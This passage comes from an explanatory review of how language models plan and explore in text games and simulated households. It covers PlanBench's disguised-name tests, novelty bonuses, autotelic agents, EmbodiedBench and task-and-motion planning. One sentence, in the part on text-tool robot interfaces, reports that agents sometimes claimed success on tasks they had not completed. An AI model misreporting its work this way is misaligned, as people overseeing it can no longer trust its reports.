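With familiar words, the hashed agent scored almost as well. With new words, it lost most of its score, because the number for a new object contained no information about where the object belonged. Albert had been trained on ordinary text that included these words before it played any games, and its score hardly changed.

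Both language models in the table were frozen, so training in the game did not change them. When Gruppi and colleagues instead trained the models on the game's rewards, scores fell. In Zork I, "bloody axe" and "kitchen" occur together early in a rewarded sequence, and training moved the model's representations of the two closer together, an association that is useless elsewhere.

The hashed agent also scored nothing in Zork I when the researchers paraphrased the text, since every reworded sentence became a new number. This is weak evidence for words over symbols, because a game that gave its states directly as symbols would have no paraphrases for the agent to handle.

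### Planning when the names are disguised

A language model has already learned a great deal about the world and usually isn't trained in the game. Researchers test how much the words help by giving the model a planning problem with all the rules and changing only the names.

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, introduced the best-known test of this kind. It uses Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which one hand rearranges stacks of blocks. The disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, replaces the names with misleading words. Here is the same plan in both versions:

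| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| Unstack B from C | Feast B from C |
| Put down B | Succumb B |
| Pick up C | Attack C |
| Stack C on B | Overcome C from B |

The facts have new names too. "B craves C" means that B is on C, and "harmony" means that the hand is empty. The prompt gives every condition and effect of every action, so the two versions are identical to a conventional planning program.

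GPT-4 solved 34.3% of 600 ordinary problems, 4.3% with the misleading words and 2% with random strings as names. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that the best conventional language model of the time solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, but no conventional model reached 5% on the disguised ones. When the prompt explained what each disguised name stood for, GPT-4 still solved only 10%. The unfamiliar names were therefore only part of the difficulty, because GPT-4 also failed to combine the translation it was given with a plan it could often make under the ordinary names. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model that generates a long chain of working before it answers, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% with misleading words and 37.3% with random strings.

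Reasoning models have since closed most of the gap. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems in eight planning domains. Their Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. They also made disguised versions by replacing the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings.

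| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Recognising familiar puzzles under the disguise doesn't explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the disguised problems. Its working shows that it regularly recognised the puzzle in four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. But the disguise reduced the number of problems it solved by seven both in those domains (from 104 to 97) and in the other four (from 141 to 134). It did generate far more text before answering the disguised problems, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

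*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) restated Blocksworld as a set of rules for rewriting an abstract graph, which removed both the names and the picture of blocks and towers. Gemini 3 Pro could still plan, but it began to fail at about 90 blocks to collect, earlier than in the ordinary version. In another series, where the towers also grew taller and more numerous, it solved larger problems in the graph version than in the ordinary one, but was less reliable on smaller problems. Names and physical intuition evidently helped with some problems and not others.

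Smaller and older models depend more heavily on names. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, a non-reasoning model, the same 40 short Blocksworld problems with more and more of the names scrambled. Its success rate fell from 67.5% with no names scrambled to 47.5% with half scrambled and 40% with all scrambled. The model never declined to answer, but it more often wrote malformed commands or actions the rules didn't allow.

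A familiar word can also be worse for planning than a meaningless one. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, gave QwQ-32B, a mid-sized reasoning model, the same puzzles under 15 different sets of names. It solved 96% of the puzzles with ordinary names but between 5% and 47% of the renamed ones, depending on the set. It did worst when the new names made sense together, as in a set about gardening with actions like "plant" and "harvest". Such words already suggest what should follow what, and the model has to set those associations aside before it can use the stated rules.

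QwQ-32B was in effect turning words back into symbols whose meaning came only from the rules, and the researchers could see this happening inside the network. As the model worked, its internal representation of "attack" moved closer to its representations of the same action under other names, and this levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. When the researchers inserted representations from late in successful attempts into the early stages of new attempts, accuracy rose from about a third to as much as 43%.

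### Letting a language model choose what to ignore

Abel and colleagues built their abstractions by solving the full problem first. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, instead had a language model guess which features of a scene mattered. Suppose a robot arm has to move "something that can hold water". Their method has three steps:

1. Software turns the camera image into a list of objects, with their names, colours and positions.
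2. GPT-4 receives the request and answers yes or no to each type of object and each colour. It might keep pans, bowls and containers, in any colour.
3. A program makes a mask of the image, with ones where the chosen objects are and zeros everywhere else.

The robot's policy learns from demonstrations, using the masks as its observations. It never receives the request or the list of names. The three steps together are a φ. A red bowl and a blue bowl with the same shape and position produce the same mask, and the masks omit objects irrelevant to the task.

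The researchers tested this on 13 simulated tasks in an environment with 29 types of object and 81 colours and textures. With 10 to 50 demonstrations, the policy succeeded more often than policies that learned from the full image and the sentence. Hand-picked features worked about as well but took people much more time. The masks also helped when objects changed colour after training or an extra object appeared. Giving the policy the chosen features as text instead of a mask worked less well, so language was more useful for selecting the relevant parts of the image than for replacing the image.

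In one task, the robot had to rotate something that could hold food. GPT-4 could pick out a pan, but the policy had to learn the angle from demonstrations because the language did not specify it. Peng and colleagues note that the method needs features that language can express, and that some, such as relative position, may be hard to put into words. The simulator also gave them perfect object labels. When they tried the method on Spot, a legged robot with a gripper, most failures happened because the software found an object but described it badly.

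With this version of the method, the agent would still have failed the potato task. GPT-4 could choose only among object types and colours, so it could not have selected the pot's size, no matter how much it had learned about pots.

### What numbered symbols would do as well

Most of the advantages in the previous section come from having discrete states and commands, and they would remain if a designer replaced every word with a number. The search for a plan, for example, would be just as small. The hashing experiment shows that numbers are also enough for learning a single game by trial and error, at least when the agent gets a list of valid commands.

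Names add information when the description leaves something out. PlanBench's prompts leave nothing out, so names would not help a perfect reasoner, and the best models' scores now depend on them much less. But if a lamp is known only as object 17, better reasoning would help a player find it only if the rules revealed what it was, for example by letting the player switch it on and examine things under it.

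An agent may also not know the rules of its environment. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) presents Pinductor, a system in which a language model proposes the rules of small grid worlds and then corrects them against what an agent has observed. Replacing the meaningful names of environments and objects with less informative labels made the model's first guesses worse, which lowered performance across the environments.

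This knowledge seems to depend more on the names than on English sentences. Valmeekam and colleagues reported that older models planned better from English than from PDDL. But *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) cites earlier work in which language models did about equally well with either once the prompt included a few examples. Ordinary PDDL has readable names such as "pick-up" and "on-table". A designer who wants both exact rules and a language model's knowledge of kitchens can therefore write the environment in PDDL with sensible names, without English descriptions.

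A model's knowledge from words is also about kitchens in general. The model can use it to suggest looking for the lamp on a desk, or checking a pot's size before choosing the microwave, but not to tell whether a particular pot will fit.

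## Exploration in text

An agent explores when it tries actions to find out what its world contains and what those actions do. Text makes this easier because most commands that a game accepts change something that matters. A robot that moves its joints at random may go days without opening a fridge, while an agent that picks at random among "open fridge", "take potato" and "go to stove" will soon open it. But text makes exploration much harder when the agent writes its own commands, because it can write almost any string of words and the game rejects nearly all of them.

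### The odds of writing a valid command

Shridhar and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they first trained their ALFWorld agent by reinforcement learning. The agent wrote each command one token at a time and received a reward only for completing a task. They estimated the probability of producing a valid ten-token command by chance at 7.02 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

An agent that picks each token with equal probability from a vocabulary of V tokens writes any particular ten-token string with probability (1/V)¹⁰. This equals 7.02 × 10⁻⁴⁴ when V is about 20,700, so that figure is the chance of writing one particular command. If a hundred commands of that length were valid, the chance of writing any one of them would still be only 7 × 10⁻⁴².

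Short commands are more likely, but the agent would still almost never write the right one. It would write a given command of three tokens, plus the marker that ends it, with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. At a million attempts per second, writing that command once would take nearly 6,000 years on average, and a household task needs several correct commands in a row. The agent made no meaningful progress, so the researchers had it imitate a rule-based expert instead. Imitation avoids the exploration problem because the expert shows the agent which commands to write.

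### Narrowing the choice of commands

Hausknecht and colleagues give similar figures for human-written games. In a game with a 700-word vocabulary, a player can form 240 billion four-word strings. The game can parse perhaps 100 million of them, and only about a hundred would change anything at a given moment.

The Jericho software can give the agent a list of valid commands. It saves the game, fills a command template with objects that are present, runs the command and checks whether the game's object tree has changed. If so, it adds the command to the list. It then restores the saved game and tries the next command. This method depends on being able to undo every command, which a robot can't do with physical actions such as throwing an egg to see whether it breaks.

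Giving an agent a list of possible actions leaves it less to explore. When Shridhar and colleagues trained agents with lists from TextWorld's engine, the agents overfitted without learning what objects are for or what actions require, and they completed no tasks in the 3D version. Such lists are still common. *PriorZero* (2026), for example, configures Zork I with 55 possible actions and Detective, an easier game, with 12.

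Templates give an agent less help than lists of valid commands. A game with 200 patterns such as "put something in something" and 700 words has about 98 million possible commands. That is still far too many to try, but about 2,400 times fewer than the possible four-word strings. Someone first has to extract the patterns and vocabulary from each game. In ALFWorld, filling the templates with the available objects sometimes produced thousands of commands for a single turn. In Hausknecht and colleagues' tests on 32 games, an agent that chose from lists of valid commands earned 10.7% of the points on average. A template agent earned 6.1%, although it also used the lists during training. An agent that picked at random from eleven common commands earned 1.8%.

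A language model can also propose the commands. *Keep CALM and Explore* (Yao, Rao et al., 2020) trained GPT-2, an early language model, on transcripts of people playing hundreds of text games, excluding the 28 test games. On each turn the resulting model, CALM, proposed 30 commands, and a reinforcement learner estimated the Q-value of each and chose among them. In Zork's living room, the proposals included "move rug", which uncovers the trap door.

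CALM's agent earned 9.4% of the points on average, compared with 5.6% for a program with hand-written rules and 13.0% for the same type of learner given lists of valid commands. In eight games, CALM's agent beat both list-based agents in the comparison. Yao and colleagues suggest that the lists contain commands that work but that no person would bother with, such as "throw egg at sword". Picking randomly from CALM's proposals earned only 1.8%, so the agent still had to learn which sensible commands were useful.

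CALM needs no access to the simulator, but it relies on transcripts of exploration that people have already done. Without training on those transcripts, GPT-2 wrote nothing that the games could parse. The method suits worlds where many such records exist.

### Paying an agent for novelty

An agent that has a manageable set of actions still needs a reason to try unfamiliar ones when rewards are rare. Researchers often supply a novelty bonus, which works as follows:

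1. The agent acts and reaches a new state.
2. The training program estimates how unfamiliar that state is. In a small world it can count visits and set the bonus to 1/√n on the nth visit, which gives 1 for the first, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth.
3. The program multiplies the bonus by a weight λ and adds it to the environment's own reward.
4. The agent learns from the total. As a state becomes familiar its bonus shrinks, and the agent does better by going elsewhere.

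Counting fails with camera images, which almost never repeat exactly. Random network distillation replaces the count with a prediction error. One neural network, with fixed random weights, turns each image into a list of numbers. A second network learns to predict those numbers from the images the agent sees. It predicts badly for unfamiliar images, so its error can serve as the novelty N(s) of a state s.

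NovelD, a later method, rewards the agent for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar territory. Its bonus is

max(N(sₜ) − αN(sₜ₋₁), 0)

and the agent receives it only on its first visit to a state in each playthrough. With α at 0.5, moving from a state with novelty 0.2 to one with novelty 0.9 earns 0.8. Moving back earns nothing.

These methods reward new images even when nothing new has happened. The standard example is a television showing static. Every frame is different, so the agent can keep earning bonuses by watching it. *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* (Tam, Roy and colleagues, 2022) points out that a person would describe every frame as a TV with no signal.

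### Measuring novelty in descriptions

If the program counts descriptions instead of images, the bonus for the television soon disappears. In a kitchen, an agent that looks at a closed microwave from a hundred angles sees a hundred new images, and each has a bonus of 1 under the counting rule. But the bonus for the description "a closed microwave" falls to 0.1 by the hundredth time, so opening the door becomes the better choice. The description is a φ, as defined earlier, that merges all these views.

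In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) kept the usual NovelD bonus and added a second, calculated from descriptions. They also changed AMIGo, a method in which a "teacher" network sets goals for the agent and earns reward when the goals prove hard but achievable. The original goals were grid coordinates to reach, and the new ones were events such as "open the red door". They tested both methods on 13 tasks in two families of grid-based games, where the environment supplied accurate descriptions.

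The messages contained no instructions for the agent. In the simpler family of tasks, there were 652 possible messages, and each task needed only 6 to 12. Giving the agent a fixed reward for every message failed. When rewards depended on novelty or difficulty, language improved average performance by 47% over AMIGo and 85% over NovelD. The advantage generally grew with map size, because a larger map has many more states but about the same number of messages.

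Tam and colleagues worked in two simulated 3D worlds, a house of toys and furniture (Playroom) and a large town (City). Their main method gave the agent a bonus for reaching states unlike those it had already met in the same playthrough. They compared states by their captions or, where there were none, by the output of an image network trained on captioned photographs. The agent's policy received only images and its instruction, and the captions affected only the bonus during training.

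Both papers tested whether the wording mattered. Mu and colleagues replaced each message with an arbitrary number, which kept the same situations grouped together. The NovelD version did about as well with numbers as with words, but the teacher version did 32% better with words. Tam and colleagues kept the captions, at about their original frequencies, but attached them to groups of images that merely looked alike. Agents trained this way learned to lift objects but did not learn to put them in places or find them. Most of the benefit therefore comes from how language groups situations. This agrees with the earlier experiment in which random hashes did as well as words within a single game.

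An agent rewarded for novelty can still try every useless thing once. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) used a language model to suggest goals worth trying. Their method, ELLM, prompts the model with a description of the agent's situation. After each action, it rewards the agent if a caption of what happened is close enough in meaning to any suggested goal. It rewards each goal only once per playthrough.

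In Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, about 65% of the model's suggestions were sensible and achievable. But it never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, and such an omission can permanently keep the agent from learning a key skill. Du and colleagues also expect the method to help less with fine manipulation, where common sense is hard to put into words.

| Experiment | Compared with | Result | How the agent acted |
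|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues, grid games | The same methods without language | 47% and 85% better | Single steps and other basic game actions |
| Tam and colleagues, Playroom | The same kind of bonus from visual features | 18–70% better sample efficiency | 46 basic actions for moving and handling objects |
| Tam and colleagues, City | The same kind of bonus from visual features | Twice the area covered, or up to three times with exact captions | Moving and turning |
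| Du and colleagues, Crafter | Novelty bonuses | About 6 achievements per playthrough, against fewer than 3 | Verb-noun commands, including useless ones such as "eat zombie" |
| Du and colleagues, Housekeep (tidying a simulated room) | Novelty bonuses | More objects put away correctly in three of four tasks | Moving, turning and looking, with one-step picking and placing |

Only Crafter gave the agent high-level commands. In the other experiments, language abstracted the state or the goal, but the agent still acted through small movements, so it never had to write a valid command. These results support using language to guide exploration in an embodied environment. They provide little evidence about whether an agent should explore in a text environment first.

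### Agents that set their own goals

The case for exploring in text comes largely from research on "autotelic" agents, which choose their own goals and reward themselves for reaching them. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* that text worlds suit this research for several reasons. Skills build on one another, as when an agent must find water before it can boil it. There are many paths to explore, and some goals are impossible, so the agent has to learn which are worth attempting. Checking whether the agent has reached a goal is also easy, because goals and observations are both text. A program can look for the words "a substance called water" in the room's description, whereas a robot would have to recognise water in an image.

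The following year, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tried this in ScienceWorld, the text environment that simulates school science. In *A Song of Ice and Fire*, they confined their agents to the kitchen and studied 14 goals that led up to freezing and boiling water. ScienceWorld has about 200,000 possible commands per turn, and even its list of valid ones contained 800 to 1,500.

An agent that chose at random from that list for 800,000 steps recorded an open, empty freezer 4,975 times and water in a running sink 68 times. It never reached any of the hard goals, which require getting water first. Random commands accomplish far more than random joint movements would, but they rarely produce a long chain of steps that depend on one another. This is evidence that exploration is still a problem in text, even though the agent doesn't have to control its movements.

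After each attempt, the learning agents received feedback from a program on which of the 14 goals they had reached, including any they hadn't been aiming for.

| Agent | Score on all goals | Score on hard goals |
|---|---|---|
| Picks goals at random from those it has reached before | 72 | 51 |
| Also takes five random actions after each attempt | 80 | 59 |
| Also continues to further goals, and prefers those it reaches about half the time | 87 | 76 |
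| Gets no feedback about goals reached by accident | 4 | 0 |
| Gets feedback about every describable change | 0 | 0 |

The differences on hard goals are uncertain because individual runs of the same agent varied widely. The failures in the last two rows are much clearer. Without feedback, the agent almost never saw a success. With feedback about everything, it collected some 50,000 goals, mostly trivial arrangements of containers inside containers, which crowded out the useful ones. Adding 100 nonsense goals did surprisingly little harm to an agent that received its goals from the researchers, as long as the feedback stayed relevant. So the agents chose their own goals from a short list that people had decided was worth learning.

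### How well recent agents explore text games

Reinforcement learning agents have improved slowly at text games. In 2020, CALM's agent averaged about 30 of the 350 points in Zork I. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) reports an average of 44 points for each of two newer agents that learn to predict the game's responses.

*Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) still called the Jericho games unsolved. It describes a family of methods based on Go-Explore, which keeps an archive of the situations an agent has discovered, picks a promising one, returns to it and explores from there. The original version picked rarely visited situations and then acted at random. A later version uses a language model to pick the situations and choose the actions. Methods that search a tree of possible futures need more than 400,000 interactions with the game. Jericho supports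 these methods by letting a program save and reload the game at will.

General-purpose language models start with far more knowledge and usually get far fewer attempts. *Playing With AI* (Gerrits, 2026) tested versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on Zork I, with up to 500 moves per run. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 75 points, and the average across models was less than 10% of the possible points. Giving the models instructions based on the game's manual or letting them reason for longer made no difference. ChatGPT 5.2 repeatedly went back to the mailbox at the start, which it had already emptied.

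*TextQuests* (2025) found much the same across 25 games. Without hints, even the best models made little progress, and they repeated earlier actions more often as the record of the game grew longer. In *Wishbringer*, most models that climbed a cliff had trouble getting back down.

These models are about a year old or older, and their scores are a poor indicator of how current models would do. By April 2026, GPT-5.4-pro could nearly finish Zork, as described earlier, but it had a map and a written guide. Such help removes much of the need to explore, so the result shows how well the model could follow and adapt known information rather than how it would do in an unmapped game.

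### Looking and undoing

Whether exploring by command resembles exploring with a body depends on what looking costs and whether mistakes last.

In many text experiments, agents can look around without having to take an action. Jericho's learning agents receive a fresh description of the room and their possessions on every turn. The software gets this description by issuing "look" and "inventory" and then restoring the saved game, so no time passes in the game. In ALFWorld, the first observation lists every place the agent can go. Even the 3D version comes with a map of these places, so the agent doesn't have to discover that they exist.

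In text games, a long move also usually takes no more commands than a short one. Suppose a lamp could be in any of ten places in the kitchen or ten in the bedroom. A text agent uses one command to go to each place, so every search order is equally good. But suppose a robot takes 2 seconds to move between places in the same room and 30 seconds to change rooms. It can visit all 20 places in 66 seconds if it finishes one room before starting the other, but needs 570 seconds if it alternates between rooms. Training in the text game would give the agent no reason to finish one room first.

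Mistakes in text games can be permanent within a single run. In one of Gerrits's runs, Claude dropped its lantern to mark its path through a maze and later entered a dark area without a light. Dropping objects is a sensible way to tell identical rooms apart, but Claude needed the lantern later. A robot that used its only torch as a marker would be in the same trouble. A language model that plays one run without reloading therefore faces a problem closer to a robot's than a reinforcement learner does, because the learner may take a million steps and restart after each failure.

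Designers can restore some of these constraints by disabling saving, making every look use a turn, and making each command use roughly the time a robot would need. The first two changes are easy, but the third requires measuring distances and durations in a real or simulated home.

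## Planning in text and plans that cannot be carried out

An agent that has explored a kitchen still has to turn what it found into a plan. According to the retention claim, an agent in a text environment faces the same planning problem as an agent with a body. Text preserves some parts of household planning much better than others.

| Part of planning | Household example | In a typical text environment |
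|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The filter goes into the coffee machine before the ground coffee | Kept |
| Preconditions | The dishwasher starts only when its door is shut | Kept, if a rule states it |
| Search | The scissors are in one of eight drawers | Kept, although distances usually cost nothing |
| Memory | The robot saw clean towels in the hall an hour before the bathroom ran out | Kept |
| Recovery | The kettle is broken, so the robot heats the water on the stove | Partly kept, because the game reports the failure |
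| Reach | A glass stands at the back of a high shelf | Lost: "take glass" works |
| Fit | A baking tray is wider than the dishwasher rack | Lost, unless a fact records it |
| Collision | A jar stands behind a row of wine glasses | Lost: the arm has no path through space |
| Force | The lid of a jam jar is stuck | Lost: "open jar" works |
| Timing | Milk boils over while the robot fetches a mug | Mostly lost, because the world usually waits for the next command |

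Designers can add back a condition that an object must fit, as described earlier for the pot. Collision is much harder to write as a condition, because whether an arm hits a glass depends on the arm's whole path and the position of everything near it. The rule would have to include the geometry of the kitchen.

Recovery from failed actions falls between the two groups. A text game prints an error when a command fails, but a robot that misses an object with its gripper gets no message unless another component detects the failure.

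### Plans that read well

In early 2022, researchers tested whether language models could plan household tasks zero-shot, meaning without further training. The models broke tasks into sensible steps, but the plans often could not run in VirtualHome, a simulated home, because the steps did not correspond to the fixed set of actions it accepts.

Suppose a model's plan for warm milk includes the step "microwave the milk for a minute". A person could follow this, but the simulator has no such action. The researchers therefore translated each step into the accepted action closest in meaning. Here that might be "switch on microwave", which runs even if the milk is still in the fridge. They also showed the model existing plans as examples. Together, these changes made far more plans executable, but people's judgments of the results showed a trade-off between executability and correctness.

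A plan can thus fail in two ways: an action in it may be impossible, or every action may run without achieving the goal. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Agent Interface*, measured both for 18 language models. They used VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, a collection of longer household activities, and divided planning into four jobs:

- Goal interpretation turns an instruction into facts that must hold at the end, such as "the fridge is not stained".
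- Subgoal decomposition lists the situations to pass through: the cloth is soaked, the agent holds it, the agent is next to the fridge, the fridge is clean.
- Action sequencing produces the commands.
- Transition modelling writes the preconditions and effects of each action in PDDL.

A language model did one job at a time, and existing data or conventional software supplied the rest, so an error in the goal could not affect the test of the commands. Three of the models scored as follows on action sequencing.

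| Model | VirtualHome: plan ran | VirtualHome: plan also reached the goal | BEHAVIOR: plan ran | BEHAVIOR: plan also reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 72% | 53% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81% | 76% | 69% | 60% |
| o1-preview | 73% | 65% | 91% | 81% |

BEHAVIOR's plans averaged 14.6 steps and VirtualHome's 8.8. Li and colleagues think this difference explains why most models' plans could be carried out less often in BEHAVIOR. Missing steps were the main problem there, stopping 36% of GPT-4o's plans but only 6% of o1-preview's. Typically, a model had the agent take something out of a closed box without opening it, or walk away from a chair without standing up. Affordance errors, where the agent tries something that the object does not allow, stopped 1% of GPT-4o's plans.

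Ordinary language also leaves out steps. Given the task "serve a meal", every model put the chicken on the table, when the correct goal had it on a plate. People say "put the chicken on the table" without mentioning the plate, because they assume it.

All of these errors concern ordering and preconditions, the parts of planning that text preserves. For BEHAVIOR, the researchers wrote a symbolic simulator that counted a plan as executable if it satisfied their rules about open boxes and empty hands. A score of 91% therefore doesn't measure whether an arm could have reached into the box.

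The transition modelling results show that a plan can easily pass a check that is too lenient. Using rules written by o1-preview, a conventional planner found a plan for 89% of the BEHAVIOR tasks, although those rules scored only 69.5 out of 100 when compared with rules written by human experts. The models tended to leave out preconditions about the state of objects. A planner that uses such rules can find plans that do not work in the environment, as with the abstractions described earlier that drop conditions.

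Newer results on this benchmark are patchy. *ReCAPA* (2026) presents a method for correcting a plan at several levels before its errors spread. It describes its BEHAVIOR results as surpassing o1-preview's, and its score for goal interpretation is higher (84.8 against 81.6). For action sequencing, however, 84% of its plans ran and 77% reached the goal, both below o1-preview's 2024 scores.

### Constraints that the instruction leaves out

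A text environment can include some physical limits, which a planner then has to notice. *GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models notice them, using 1,500 text scenarios, mostly in laboratories, offices and other workplaces, where objects have properties such as weight and temperature. An agent told only to clear a workbench might find a mug that it can lift, a 50 kg cable spool that it can't, and a coffee stain that it can only remove with a cloth.

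They tested 15 models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 4.6. The ten that they class as frontier models scored as follows.

| Kind of task | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct command | Put a named cup on a named table | 85–97% |
| Finding a tool | Clean a table, which requires picking up something to clean it with | 73–90% |
| Noticing that help is needed | Move a table that is too heavy for one agent | 78–93% |
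| Comparing properties | Move the heaviest cup | 42–78% |
| Comparison and tool together | Clean the heaviest table | 54–79% |
| Tool and teamwork together | Repair a broken television with a partner | 32–53% |

Wang and colleagues summarise this as a drop from 85–96% to 29–53% when an action's feasibility depends on something the instruction leaves out. The 29–53% range comes only from the hardest category. Good models score much higher when there is a single hidden constraint. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right tool in 90% of tasks and correctly identified that it needed help in 91%. It scored lower on comparing properties (56%), and the much older GPT-4o scored highest on that task (78%).

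Giving a planner more facts did not always help. Agents normally had to explore to find objects and learn their properties. When the researchers showed Qwen2.5-72B the complete state of the environment, its success at finding tools rose from 56% to 84%, but its success at noticing that it needed help fell from 65% to 43%. They think the relevant object's weight got lost among irrelevant properties. This matters for the repair described earlier, which makes a correct plan possible by adding a fact for every object and container that might not fit together, because a language model still has to pick out the relevant fact.

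After training on about 20,000 steps from successful attempts, a small model with 3 billion parameters improved from 0.6% to 76% on direct commands, but only from 1.5% to 5.5% on noticing that it needed help.

Like Zork's chimney, GroundAct includes a weight limit in the planning problem, but the agent reads the object's weight from a list. A robot would have to guess the weight from the object's appearance or lift the object to find out. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings need testing on physical robots.

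### The same models with smaller actions

*EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 vision-language models on 1,128 high-level and low-level tasks in four simulated environments. In the two high-level environments, EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat, a model chose commands such as "find an apple" or "open the fridge". The other two were low-level. In EB-Navigation, the model moved and turned in small steps. In EB-Manipulation, it controlled a robot arm by writing seven numbers for each action: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper.

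Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on the high-level tasks, with 64% in EB-ALFRED and 68% in EB-Habitat. GPT-4o scored highest on the low-level tasks, with 58% in EB-Navigation and 29% in EB-Manipulation. These models are now old, so the contrast between high-level and low-level tasks is more informative than the scores themselves.

The researchers also removed the camera images. GPT-4o did about as well from text alone on the high-level tasks, even though they take place in 3D homes. Its score went from 56% to 58% in EB-ALFRED and from 59% to 56% in EB-Habitat. In EB-Navigation, it fell from 58% to 17%. The simulator also told GPT-4o whether each command had worked and sometimes why it had failed. Removing this feedback lowered its score on the basic EB-ALFRED tasks by 10 percentage points.

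In a sample of GPT-4o's failures, Yang and colleagues attributed only 4% of those in EB-ALFRED to perception, compared with 33% in EB-Manipulation. This partly supports retention. Much of what makes a household task hard at the level of commands, such as remembering every step, is equally hard in text. It also means we can learn little from a high score on these tasks about the lower half of the table at the start of this section.

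### Checking a plan against geometry

The standard reply to the objection that abstract plans ignore geometry is that a second planner can check them. In task and motion planning, a symbolic planner proposes a sequence of commands, and a geometric planner checks whether the robot's body can perform them. If a check fails, the symbolic planner receives the reason as a new constraint.

Suppose a one-armed robot has to bring a jar of mustard from the fridge to the table, and a milk carton stands in front of the jar.

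1. The symbolic planner proposes five commands: "go to fridge", "open fridge", "take mustard", "go to table" and "put mustard on table".
2. The geometric planner finds a route to the fridge and a way to pull the door. For "take mustard", it tries 200 positions of the gripper around the jar. For each one, it calculates the joint angles that would put the gripper there and looks for a path that touches nothing else. From the front, every path hits the carton. From above, the arm hits the next shelf.
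3. The geometric planner reports that the milk blocks the mustard. The symbolic planner adds the fact blocks(milk, mustard) and a rule that the robot can't take an object while something blocks it.
4. The symbolic planner searches again. The new plan has seven commands, with "take milk" and "put milk on counter" before "take mustard".
5. The geometric planner checks the new plan. It finds a grasp for the carton, a free spot on the counter and, with the carton gone, a clear path to the jar. Only now does the robot move.

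The first plan was valid in text but could not be carried out in the kitchen, so the abstraction lacked downward refinement. The added constraint fixed the abstraction for this one jar. The geometric planner found the obstruction that mattered, so nobody had to list every possible obstruction in advance.

Each check in the loop takes computing time, and 200 failed grasps do not prove that no grasp exists. The geometric planner also needs a 3D model of the fridge, including the parts the robot can't see. It checks reach, fit and collision more easily than force, since a clear path to a jar doesn't show whether its lid will turn.

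Chen and colleagues, whose BISON system appeared earlier, divide methods of this kind into two families. One alternates between searching for commands and sampling movements, as in the mustard example. The other treats finding the commands and movements as one large constraint satisfaction problem. Some later systems learn to predict which commands are feasible. Chen and colleagues also note that some of these methods struggle when the robot can see only part of its surroundings.

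Many systems that combine a language model with a symbolic planner check a plan's logic but not its geometry. *TGPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to turn requests such as "clean up the house for a festival gathering" into a series of PDDL subgoals. If a symbolic planner could solve every subgoal, the reward was a score for how fully the plan met the request. Otherwise, the reward was zero. The first mustard plan would still count as solvable unless the PDDL rules mentioned blocked objects.

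Another approach is to let the robot try an action and report what went wrong. *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz et al., 2026) connects language models to a simulated household robot through text tools. The grabbing tool reports a failure if the object is out of reach or the robot already holds something, and the placing tool reports when a spot is occupied. The model can then change its plan using information about reach and, in a simple form, about fit. Grasping remains abstract, since any object close enough to the end of the arm attaches to it. Even with these messages, the agents sometimes reported success on tasks they had not completed.

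Task and motion planning makes text plans executable, but it weakens the retention claim. Moving the milk is a planning decision needed only because of geometry, so an agent that practises in a text game without blocked objects never has to make it. The designer could add "blocks" to the game's rules, and the agent would learn to clear obstacles in general, but only a geometric check can tell which objects block which in a particular fridge.

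### How failures add up

A plan can pass every check and still fail because a robot does not perform each command reliably. If a plan has six steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole plan succeeds with probability p⁶. This is 74% when each step succeeds 95% of the time, and 26% when each succeeds 80% of the time.

If each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p and the robot may try twice, the step succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)², because it fails only when both attempts fail.

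| Attempts allowed per step | Plan succeeds at 95% per attempt | Plan succeeds at 80% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 26% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 78% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 95% |

A robot that succeeds 80% of the time and can retry once is therefore slightly better off than one that succeeds 95% of the time and can't. But this calculation assumes that the robot notices every failure, that failures do no damage and that a second attempt has the same chance as the first. Each assumption matters a good deal. With 80% per attempt and one retry:

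- If the robot notices only half its failures, the plan succeeds 46% of the time.
- If a quarter of failures are permanent, as when an egg breaks, it succeeds 61% of the time.
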